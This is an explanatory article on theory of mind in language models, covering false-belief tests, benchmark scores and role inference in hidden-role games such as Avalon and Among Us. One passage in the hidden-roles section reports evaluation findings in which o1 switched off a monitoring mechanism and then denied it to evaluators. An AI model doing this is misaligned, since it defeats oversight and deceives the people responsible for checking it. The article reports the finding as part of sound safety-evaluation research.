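# Theory of mind and inference of hidden roles in language-model agents

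## What are theory of mind and hidden-role games?

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. Someone who sees a colleague pat one coat pocket after another will conclude that the colleague wants something, perhaps keys, and believes it is in the coat. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Among Us and Avalon rely heavily on this capacity. In these games, an informed minority knows who is on its team and secretly works against an uninformed majority, which has to find out who the minority are.

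Since about 2023, researchers have had language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) play these games against one another, partly to learn how well the models read other players. In most of the games the players talk, so a model may do well as much by arguing well as by reading others well. If the designers remove the talking, players have only one another's actions as evidence.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

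The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They defined an individual as having a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. Their definition does not require the theory to be complete or even accurate, and they left those questions for later.

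Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas, and after each one she chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem, in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that she attributed to the actor a purpose (getting the bananas) and knowledge of how to achieve it.

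They also considered rival explanations. Sarah could not have been matching objects between video and photograph, because every scene contained the same objects. But she might have been completing a sequence familiar from her own life, and this experiment alone could not rule that out. The same doubt applies to most later work on animals and machines, since a subject can predict behaviour correctly from learned regularities in behaviour, without any notion of a mind.

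In the videotapes, the actor's beliefs about the bananas were true, so an observer could answer correctly using only the facts of the scene. The false-belief test, which developmental psychologists took up in the following years, uses a character whose belief is false. In its best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is without considering Sally's belief. According to *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017), most three-year-olds consistently name the real location on such tasks rather than guessing at random. Children start to pass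 at around four.

Psychologists classify these questions by order. "Where is the marble?" is a zero-order question, and "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is a first-order question. A second-order question is about what one person thinks another believes. In the story that Arslan and colleagues use, a boy called Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer and goes out. His sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat sees this through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. The second-order question is "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?", and the correct answer is the drawer. Children typically start to get this right one to three years after they pass the first-order test.

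The wrong answer "toy box" is hard to interpret because the chocolate is there and Murat knows it. In a modified version of the story, the children's mother moves the chocolate again, to the TV stand, while both children are away, so each order of reasoning leads to a different place. When Arslan and colleagues gave stories of this kind to 72 five- and six-year-olds, only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order, meaning that the child considered another person's view but stopped one step short, and 29% were zero-order. Adults have limits too, and according to Premack and Woodruff, people become uncomfortable at about four levels of embedding.

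In all of these tests, the subject answers questions about a situation it is not part of. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, call this a third-person test and warn that success in it may not carry over to second-person settings, where the subject deals with the other party directly. A story also supplies facts that a participant would often lack. Language models have taken many story tests, but a player in a hidden-role game is in the second-person position, and some of the other players have good reason to mislead.

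### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own it only produces text, but it becomes an agent when another program connects it to an environment in a loop. *AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024) builds such a loop for a text version of Among Us. At each step, the game program describes what the player can see (the room and the other players in it) and lists the available actions. The model receives this text with its instructions and a running summary of what it has seen and done, and it returns text that names an action, such as moving to another room or voting against a player. The program carries out the action, updates the game and writes the next observation.

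The agent has a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action given the current observation and the memory. In AMONGAGENTS, the policy is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions and has no special training for the game. The agent receives only the information that the program puts into words. If it fails to suspect the right player, it may have reasoned badly, or the summary of earlier steps may have left out the observation that pointed to that player.

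### Three hidden-role games

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines these games, which players often call social deduction games. The game randomly divides the players into two teams, and whatever one team gains, the other loses. Each player privately learns which team they are on, and members of the informed team, usually the minority, also learn everyone else's team.

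**Werewolf**, also known as Mafia, alternates between night and day. At night, the werewolves secretly agree on a victim. During the day, all surviving players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to eliminate someone. In the standard variant described in *A Moderatorless Protocol for WEREWOLF* (2026), the village side wins if it eliminates every werewolf, and the werewolves win as soon as they make up at least half of the surviving players. Most villagers know only their own role, but one villager, the Seer (the detective in Mafia), can check another player's side at night.

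Even this small amount of reliable information makes a large difference. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that with a single detective, the two sides have comparable chances of winning only if the mafia grows in proportion to the total number of players.

**Among Us** adds a physical setting, a spaceship. Most players are crewmates, who move between rooms completing assigned tasks, and the rest are impostors, who try to kill them. In Chi and colleagues' version, there are 14 rooms, and players generally know only what happens in the room they are in, although a security room has cameras covering other rooms. Only impostors can kill or jump between unconnected rooms. They also know which tasks all the players have in common, so they can stand where those tasks are done and pretend to work.

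When someone reports a body or presses the emergency button, the survivors meet, hold three rounds of discussion and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out all the impostors, while the impostors win by eliminating the crewmates or lasting until time runs out. Players can observe much more behavior than in Werewolf, such as who was near the body, who followed whom and who never seems to finish a task.

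**Avalon** has no map, and in its basic form nobody leaves the game. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes the five-player version as follows.

1. Three players are loyal (the "Resistance") and two are spies. The spies know each other. One loyal player is Merlin, who knows everyone's role, and one spy is the Assassin.
2. There are up to five missions. For each, one player proposes a team. The team sizes are 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3, as *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) lists them.
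3. All five players vote on the proposal simultaneously and in public. If at least three approve, the team goes. Otherwise the next player makes a proposal, and if five proposals in a row fail, the spies win the game.
4. Each member of an approved team secretly plays a card for success or failure. Loyal players must play success, while spies may play either. A single failure card sinks the mission. Everyone learns how many failure cards there were, but not who played them.
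5. Three failed missions give the spies the game. After three successful ones the Assassin names the player they take to be Merlin. A correct guess wins the game for the spies, and a wrong one leaves the victory with the loyal side.

Implementations differ on whether the spies can win by deadlock. In *AvalonBench* (2023), a software version for testing language models, they cannot, because the fifth proposed team goes on the mission without a vote.

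There are ten possible pairs of spies among five players. With three candidates for Merlin and two for the Assassin, that makes 60 possible role assignments, all equally likely at the start. An ordinary loyal player knows only their own role, so they begin with six possible pairs. If a two-person mission fails, at least one member is certainly a spy. A successful mission is much weaker evidence, because a spy may play success to earn trust. A public vote is weaker still, since both sides can have reasons to approve or reject the same team.

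Merlin's position shows why researchers associate the game with theory of mind. Merlin knows the spies from the start and wants to keep them off missions, but the Assassin can learn something from every well-aimed vote. To vote well, Merlin has to consider what the Assassin will conclude about Merlin's knowledge, which is second-order reasoning of the kind in the chocolate story. Although the rules are short, Serrino and colleagues calculated that players can face at least 10^56 distinguishable situations, more than the number of positions in chess.

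### Reading others and swaying others

People normally talk a great deal when playing all three games. According to the publisher's description of *The Resistance*, the game from which Avalon derives, players may say anything at any time, and discussion and deception are as important as logical deduction. Most of what players say is what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning messages that players can send without penalty and that listeners cannot verify.

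A player can therefore win through behavioural inference or rhetorical persuasion. Behavioural inference means working out a player's role or aims from what the player does. Rhetorical persuasion means changing what others believe or choose by how one argues, whether or not one has modelled their minds. A loyal player who has identified both spies may still lose by failing to convince the others. A spy may also escape detection by denying accusations fluently, even with no insight into the other players.

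Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, made this mixture unusually easy to see by reducing Mafia to a single conversation. In their version, Mini-Mafia, one villager always dies in the night and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The detective, the mafioso and the remaining villager then hold two rounds of discussion and vote. The villager effectively decides the outcome, because the other two have every reason to vote against each other. In one sample game, the detective immediately said that she had investigated Bob and that he was the mafioso. Bob called the claim suspiciously convenient. The villager said she was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted against her. The mafia won, but the result alone does not show whether the villager judged badly, Bob argued well or the detective put her case poorly.

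Across many games the three contributions can be estimated. Costa and Vicente model the mafia's chance of winning, p, as

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), m stands for the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d for the detective's skill at disclosing what they know, and v for the villager's sensitivity to the difference. With v set to 1, the mafia wins about 73% of games if m exceeds d by one point, and about 27% if d exceeds m by one point. The villager is equally perceptive in both cases. A win rate from a game with talk is thus a poor measure of how well any one player reads the others. Even v, in this design, concerns the reading of speech, since the villager sees next to nothing of what the other two have done.

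The more direct remedy is a silent game, in which players cannot exchange messages and must infer roles from actions and votes. In *SocialGrid*, Shindo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built one modeled on Among Us. Agents move around a grid, watch one another, and then vote independently based on their own observations. The designers left out discussion "to isolate behavioral inference from verbal persuasion", so that a model could not make up for poor observation with rhetorical skill. Without discussion, voters also have no convincing speaker to follow, and a suspected impostor cannot talk its way out.

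Silencing players removes more than rhetoric, however, because talk also lets honest players pool information. Carminati and colleagues show how much this can help with a three-player game. Each player receives a card, and two of the cards mean "loyal" and one means "spy". After a public discussion, all three vote at once to elect a winner, whose team takes the game. If the two loyal cards look the same, the loyal side can win at most two times in three, because the spy can say whatever a loyal player would say. If the loyal cards carry different symbols, the loyal side can always win, without anyone having to sound convincing. Each player announces a symbol, and the spy must either repeat one of the two loyal symbols or stand out by announcing neither. Any player who is alone in claiming one of the loyal symbols must therefore be loyal. A silent game thus measures something narrower than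 success at finding hidden opponents by all available means.

Players can deceive each other without speaking. An impostor can pretend to work at a task, and a spy can play a success card. Observers therefore have to interpret actions that players may have chosen for how they would look to others.

The same problem can arise when one member of a group of cooperating AI agents has other aims. Carminati and colleagues list compromised machines in a computer network and misaligned AI systems among the real cases that fit their definition. The fit is loose, because players of Avalon know there are exactly two spies, whereas the operators of a group of AI agents may not know whether there are any. An agent's reports about itself are close to cheap talk for the others. Aoshima and Akiyama describe tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research in which OpenAI's model o1 discovered that a monitoring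 mechanism conflicted with its assigned task. The model could rewrite a configuration file to switch off the monitoring and, when the evaluators asked about it later, deny all knowledge. Its answers would have misled anyone who relied on them, but the altered file remained as evidence of what it had done.

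## What do question-and-answer tests show about theory of mind in language models?

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Michal Kosinski of Stanford University suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models without anyone designing it. Stories are full of characters with desires and mistaken beliefs, so a model that learns to continue them could benefit from tracking what each character knows. Kosinski supported the idea with false-belief tests, but in the same month, February 2023, a critic changed small details of those tests and the model failed them. Researchers have argued since then about what correct answers show. Their tests measure literal theory of mind, which is whether a model answers questions about mental states correctly, rather than whether it acts well on those answers.

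### The transparent bag

Kosinski used two kinds of story. One follows the pattern of Sally and her marble. The other involves a container with a misleading label. In one example, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. The model then completes a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the sentence was about what Sam would see on opening the bag, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. Its answers distinguished the bag's actual contents from Sam's belief. GPT-3.5 solved 90% of the tasks in this first version of the study.

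Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered these stories so that the character no longer had any reason to be wrong. His best-known item, slightly reworded, is this:

> A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. The bag is clear plastic, so anyone can see the contents. The bag is labeled "chocolate", not "popcorn". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label. She believes that the bag is full of ...

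The right answer is now "popcorn", because Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. The item is useful because it distinguishes between methods of answering that produce the same answer in the original story.

| Method of answering | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Name what is in the bag | popcorn (wrong) | popcorn (right) |
| Name what is on the label | chocolate (right) | chocolate (wrong) |
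| Work out what Sam can know | chocolate (right) | popcorn (right) |

GPT-3.5 mostly answered as if it were simply naming the label. But when the story ended with Sam being delighted by her find and the model had to name the food she loves, it preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a wrong answer here too, but later traced the difference to an extra space between two sentences of his prompt, so this result is weak evidence for either side.

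GPT-3.5 made similar errors on other altered versions. It still answered "chocolate" when Sam could not read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, even though he moved it. This item is weaker evidence than the others because the story also includes the statement that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away.

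Ullman argued that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplication problems correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned 99% of multiplication. Kosinski replied that Ullman had used only two of Kosinski's 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures gives no estimate of how often a model fails. A model can also answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Poor children once failed an intelligence-test item because they did not know what a regatta was, and a model might fail because it does not understand transparency.

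Kosinski also made his tests much stricter. Each task now had eight versions of a story: one with a false belief, three controls in which the character's belief is true, and the same four with the two objects swapped. The model completed two sentences per version, one about the facts and one about the belief, and had to get all 16 right. Someone guessing between the two words would do that about once in 65,000 attempts. GPT-3.5 went from solving 90% of tasks to 20%, mostly because of the controls, so many of its earlier successes had not depended on whether the character had reason to be mistaken. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in a meta-analysis of 178 studies. In one control, a cousin tells Sam to ignore the label and Sam believes the cousin. GPT-4 gave "popcorn" a probability of 99.6%, while GPT-3.5 had failed a very similar item. But none of the new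 controls involved a transparent container.

### Clever Hans and the human comparison

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) suspected that language models were doing something similar to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. One group at the time credited GPT-4 with "a very advanced theory of mind", as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) recall in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Shapira and colleagues objected that this verdict rested on about ten examples. They applied Ullman's alterations systematically to Kosinski's stories, and the resulting 183 test items let them measure how often models failed.

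GPT-4 answered 97.5% of questions correctly on the original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move, and 68.8% on questions about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent or when the object sat on top of them in plain view. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those last two, and 93.8% on questions about the person who had moved the object. Newer models had improved on the original stories and those in which the character is told about the move, but had become worse on the other three kinds. Shapira and colleagues offered a partial explanation. People seldom write down the obvious, so stories in which a character sees an object and knows where it is are unusual. Models trained to be helpful may also assume that every detail matters, even a label that has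 become irrelevant.

Critics had assumed that people would pass the altered items. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave such items to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did poorly, as in the earlier studies. The human result weakens the argument that a model has no theory of mind because it fails altered items, since few would draw that conclusion about the people.

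In the main part of their study, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on five established tests. The models and the people were all close to perfect on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, interpreting hints and explaining stories that involve behaviour such as misdirection, and worse only at faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just bought and hung new curtains when Lisa tells her they are horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story leaves this unclear. When the experimenters asked which was more likely, it chose correctly every time, so it could draw the inference but had avoided committing to it.

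LLaMA2 beat people on the faux pas test, but its score is not good evidence of theory of mind, because the expected answer is always that the speaker did not know. A model that attributes ignorance to everybody would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues checked this with new stories, some of which implied that the speaker did know, and LLaMA2 answered those no differently from stories that gave no sign either way. Tests of agents in hidden-role games can mislead in the same way, because an agent that suspects everyone will look perceptive if all the players it judges are spies.

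### Do models misread minds or physical facts?

A model could fail the transparent-bag item because it does not track beliefs, or because it does not know what transparency implies. Shapira and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that a blind baby would presumably also lack this knowledge of physics. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tried to find out which step goes wrong. They added one missing inference at a time to 14 stories with transparent containers, then sampled 20 answers per story from each model.

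| Added to the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

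Guessing between the two foods would give about 50%, so with nothing added both models were following the label. Stating the physical fact made no difference. Saying that the character looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised the contents corrected most of GPT-4's errors. The fourth and fifth rows are checks on other explanations, such as the longer text or the mere mention of a mental act, which account for only part of the gain.

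Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, take these results to show that the errors stem more from a limited model of the world than from a failure to represent beliefs. This has some plausibility, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. But the second row of the table fits this explanation poorly, because GPT-4 did no better when told outright that anyone could see inside. It failed to infer what Sam knew from what she could see. Pi and colleagues describe that inference as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, and once the story says that Sam recognises the popcorn, very little about her mind remains to be inferred. Limited knowledge of the physical world is a fair concern when designing such items, but it does not explain this failure.

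### General ability or familiar patterns

If models have a general ability to work out what others believe, they should answer correctly whenever the text contains the necessary information, even in unusual stories, and their answers to different questions about the same situation should agree. When they fail, it should be because a specific premise is missing, and supplying it should help. If models instead match familiar patterns, they should do well on well-known types of story and badly when a detail makes the usual answer wrong, and most of their mistakes should consist of giving the usual answer.

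GPT-4's results from 2023 fit neither prediction fully. Its 0% on containers in plain view is hard to reconcile with a general ability, as are its errors, which followed the label instead of scattering. But stored answers alone cannot explain how it correctly completed 16 sentences across eight versions of a new story, since the right word changed between versions. Nor can they explain the gain that Pi and colleagues found with their repaired stories, which were no closer to the originals than the ones GPT-4 had failed. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 could use a stated or strongly implied mental state to predict what a person would say or do, but did not reliably infer the mental state from what the person had perceived, as players must do in a hidden-role game.

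In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter on Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend treating the question as animal researchers do. Experimenters would rule out simpler explanations one by one, such as learned associations, and build a case from several kinds of evidence. The concern that the chimpanzee Sarah was only completing familiar sequences applies more strongly to language models, which have learned from a large part of everything people have written, including papers on theory of mind.

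### Contamination of training data

Models can score higher on test items that appeared in their training data, a problem called contamination. Most researchers have responded by writing new items. Kosinski used scenarios written in August 2021 by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis, and tested models trained on data collected before September 2021. Strachan and colleagues added new items with the same logic as the published ones but different content. The models still scored close to perfect on false beliefs. Across the tests where the researchers compared the two sets, only GPT-3.5 on faux pas did clearly worse on the new items, so memorised wording explains little of the models' success.

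Writing new questions does not remove a model's familiarity with their form, however. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,860 questions written from scratch, covering eight types of task. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% across the tasks and a group of graduate students averaged 85.4%, but GPT-4 did better than the students on the false-belief questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many published examples of such tasks and to their rigid template, in which one person moves something while another is absent. A model that has learned the template can apply it to new names and objects.

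Nobody outside the companies can measure how much of this has happened, because the training data of the GPT models is secret. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from one well-known benchmark. Ullman declined to publish a systematic generator of altered items because he expected that developers would train on its output and that models would then pass without anyone learning what they had acquired. The transparent-bag item has been public since February 2023, so a correct answer from a recent model is much less informative than GPT-3.5's wrong answer was.

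### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent test, *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), has 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English that cover 46 tasks from psychology. Of the 22 models tested, those in Meta's Llama-2 series from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max passed 80% by late 2025. Average scores across all models were 90% to 100% for most questions on tasks found in earlier benchmarks, but below 60% for a substantial share of questions on tasks new to such benchmarks. Familiarity with the older tasks could explain this gap, although the new tasks may just be harder.

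The models did especially poorly on questions about what another person can perceive from where they are. The median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Tong and colleagues found this to be a bottleneck for all the models. Games such as Among Us constantly require this kind of judgement, since players have to work out who could have witnessed what. The models had to answer at once, without any written reasoning, which may have hurt them on spatial problems. The benchmark could also be a little easier for GPT-5.1 than for other models, because GPT-5.1 generated most of the items from the research team's examples, and the team then revised or discarded items on which its answers differed from those of human annotators.

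FANToM, which Kim and colleagues published in 2023, is closer to group conversation. Several people chat, one of them leaves, the others share some new information, and the absent person may come back. The model reads the whole conversation, then answers several questions about the same piece of information: what a given person believes about it, who could answer a question about it, and who has had access to it. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. The best model tested, GPT-4, did this in 12.3% of cases, compared with 87.5% for people.

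In a 2026 rerun, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored above 60%. The comparison with 2023 is approximate, because the rerun used only 174 of the 870 sets of questions and a small language model graded the answers. But the rise from 12% to over 60% is far too large for these differences to explain. The models did best when choosing between two descriptions of a person's belief, and worse when listing everyone who knew something. People had scored almost the same on every form of question, as expected if they consulted a single picture of who knows what.

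The models sometimes credited people with too much knowledge and sometimes with too little. Claude Opus 4.8 answered that a man knew a story told before he joined the conversation. GPT-5.5 tended to leave people off its lists of who knew something unless the text explicitly confirmed that they had taken it in. A few test items were flawed. In one, Collin greets Nina as Elena, who had earlier heard about his family's New Year tradition. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina does not know about the tradition. The model answered that he thinks she does, which is reasonable if Collin has confused the two women.

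### From an action to the belief or goal behind it

In most of these tests, the text describes what a character has seen or heard, and the model predicts what the character believes or will do. A player looking for a spy has to reason backwards, from what someone did to the belief or goal that led to it. In the story of the cat, if John left the cat in the basket but goes straight to the box when he returns, he has probably learned that Mark moved it. This inference depends on knowing that John wants the cat. If he might want something else from the box, his action reveals much less about his beliefs. BigToM, a benchmark that Gandhi and colleagues published in 2023, includes questions that ask the model to infer a character's belief from an action. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists BigToM among the multiple-choice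 tests that combine templates with text written by an AI system.

Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MuMA-ToM*, built this dependence into their test. It has 900 questions about 225 interactions between two people in a simulated household, which the model follows partly through video and partly through text. In one example, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica directs him to a cabinet in the bedroom, but he opens it and finds no magazine. Jessica may have misled him on purpose, or she may have tried to help and been wrong. The model is therefore told to assume that she knows what is in the cabinet, and has to say whether she is most likely helping Kevin, hindering him or indifferent to his goal. The correct answer is that she is hindering him. Some scenes have no dialogue. In one, Sarah moves a book that David has just put on a desk, and the model has to say what she must have believed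 David wanted if she was trying to help.

People answered 94.4% of the questions about helping and hindering correctly. GPT-4o scored 39.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.9%, where guessing among the three options would give 33%. The best of the general models, Video-LLaMA 2, reached 45.6%. Some of the same models did well on questions about a person's beliefs, where LLaVA 1.6 34B scored 93.6%. According to Shi and colleagues, most models could handle belief questions if the person was assumed to be helping, but consistently struggled if the person was assumed to be hindering. They often failed to distinguish deliberate obstruction from an attempt to help that went wrong. An Avalon player faces a similar problem when someone proposes a team that then fails. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how 2026 models would perform.

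The models could have misread physical facts here too, since they had to interpret video in which objects were often small or hidden. Shi and colleagues tested this possibility by giving GPT-4o a correct account of everyone's actions. Its overall score rose only from 50.6% to 53.2%, so most of its errors came from misinterpreting the actions rather than failing to see them.

Shi and colleagues got a much larger improvement with LIMP, a system that turns each possible answer into a hypothesis about what the person believes and wants. LIMP then has GPT-4o estimate, step by step, how probable the person's actions and remarks would be under each hypothesis, and favours the one that makes them most probable. Suppose a woman puts a potato in the fridge and then truthfully tells someone who is looking for one where it is. GPT-4o rates that remark as very unlikely for a person who wants to hinder,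 which counts strongly against that hypothesis. LIMP raised the score on helping and hindering to 67.7% and the overall score to 76.6%. When Shi and colleagues removed the step-by-step comparison, the overall score fell back to 55.3%. GPT-4o was evidently much better at judging what someone with a given aim would do than at naming the aim from what the person had done.

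## How can actions alone reveal a hidden role?

LIMP improved on GPT-4o because it asked, for every hypothesis, how probable the observed actions would be if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, turns such estimates into beliefs. In a hidden-role game, each hypothesis is a complete role assignment, which gives every player a role. After seeing an action, the observer updates the belief in each assignment as follows:

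new belief ∝ old belief × probability of the action under that assignment

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer does this multiplication for every assignment, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new beliefs add up to 1. Together, these new beliefs make up the observer's role belief.

Sometimes the rules of the game make an action impossible under an assignment. The last factor is then zero, which rules out the assignment permanently, however likely it seemed before. Applying this hard constraint requires no assumptions about how spies tend to play. In Among Us, for example, only impostors can jump between unconnected rooms, so a crewmate who sees a player do this knows that the player is an impostor.

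Most actions are open to players in any role but are more likely from some roles than others. These actions provide soft evidence. To use it, the observer needs a behaviour model, which is the assumed probability that a player with a given role takes a given action. DeepRole, the Avalon program built by Serrino and colleagues, combines hard constraints and soft evidence in a single formula over all 60 role assignments.

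### A worked example from Avalon

Player 1 is loyal and wants to know which two of players 2, 3, 4 and 5 are the spies. Merlin and the Assassin are left out for simplicity. There are six possible pairs of spies, each with a probability of 1/6. Players 2 and 3 go on a mission, and the result is one fail card and one success card. Loyal players must play success, and Player 1 assumes that each spy on a mission plays fail with probability 0.8, independently of the other.

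If players 2 and 3 are both spies, either could be the one who held back, so the probability of a single fail card is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If exactly one of them is a spy, the probability is 0.8. If neither is, a fail card is impossible.

| Spies | Old belief | Probability of one fail card | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.167 | 0.32 | 0.053 | 0.091 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.167 | 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.227 |
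| 2 and 5 | 0.167 | 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.227 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.167 | 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.227 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.167 | 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.227 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.587, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. A player's probability of being a spy is the sum of the last-column values in the rows that include that player. For Player 2 this is 0.091 + 0.227 + 0.227, or about 0.55, and Player 3 has the same probability. Players 4 and 5 each appear in two surviving rows and have a probability of about 0.45.

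Most of this result comes from the hard constraint. Ruling out the pair 4 and 5 and treating the other five pairs as equally likely would give players 2 and 3 each a 0.60 probability of being a spy, and players 4 and 5 each a 0.40 probability. The behaviour model then narrows the gap a little, because two spies on the same mission would more often have played two fail cards than one.

Player 1 also remembers that Player 4 voted to approve this team. Suppose a spy approves such a team with probability 0.8 and a loyal player with probability 0.5. The beliefs from the first table are now the old beliefs.

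| Spies | Old belief | Probability that Player 4 approves | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.071 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.227 | 0.8 | 0.182 | 0.286 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.227 | 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.179 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.227 | 0.8 | 0.182 | 0.286 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.227 | 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.179 |

This time the products add up to 0.636. Player 4 rises to 0.57, players 2 and 3 are at 0.54, and Player 5 falls to 0.36. The vote came before the mission, but the order does not matter because the observer multiplies the same numbers either way.

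The probability that Player 5 is a spy fell even though Player 1 examined nothing that Player 5 did. There are exactly two spies and at least one of them went on the mission, so players 4 and 5 cannot both be spies, and evidence against one makes the other less likely to be a spy. An observer who kept a separate probability for each player would miss this connection. After the mission, for instance, they would multiply 0.45 by 0.45 and get a chance of about 20% that players 4 and 5 are both spies, which the fail card has already ruled out. However, the number of whole assignments grows quickly with the number of players and roles, so larger games may need shortcuts such as factor graphs, which split one big calculation into small linked ones.

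If the assumed probabilities match how the players really behave, and the calculation uses all the available evidence, it is an ideal observer, which means that no other method can do better on average. It can still often be wrong. Given the evidence in the example, Player 1's best choice is to accuse Player 4, which would be correct 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a random accusation. A low success rate can therefore result from weak evidence as well as poor reasoning.

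### How much depends on the behaviour model

The fail card was informative under any reasonable assumption about spies. How informative a success would have been depends on how often spies play fail, which the rules don't determine. If spies play fail with probability 0.8, a success would have lowered the probability that Player 2 is a spy from 0.50 to 0.24, since a spy would probably have made the mission fail. If spies are patient and play fail with a probability of only 0.2, the same success would have lowered it only to 0.46.

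What the vote reveals depends entirely on the behaviour model. Suppose that spies approve such teams with probability 0.5, just as loyal players do. The update then multiplies every row of the second table by the same number, which cancels in the division, so the probability that Player 4 is a spy stays at 0.45. An observer who still assumed 0.8 for spies would raise it to 0.57, even though the vote carried no information. If spies knew that observers reasoned this way, they could reject these teams on purpose. Under the assumed model, a rejection would lower Player 4's probability to 0.25, so a spy could look much less suspicious by giving up one vote.

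A good enough deceiver limits what any observer can learn, however intelligent. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel proved a strong version of this for the game *Mafia* without detectives. The mafia can follow whatever strategy the citizens adopt, "pretending to be citizens", until they have a majority. The citizens therefore cannot do better than eliminating a random player each day, however much they talk. In the best strategy, each player simultaneously announces a random number, and the sum determines who is eliminated.

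Against such an opponent, the mafia has a comparable chance of winning when its size is proportional to the square root of the number of players, so a game with 100 times as many players needs only about ten times as many mafiosi to stay balanced. According to *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026), later researchers corrected and strengthened this analysis.

Brand worked out optimal play for one mafioso against a group that includes one detective. During the day, the mafioso acts exactly as a villager would, because the others would vote out a mafioso who visibly acted differently. With four players, this imitation wins the mafioso two games in three, while posing as the detective would win only half. Villagers do better than random elimination only because the detective can check players' roles directly, and imitation doesn't affect the results.

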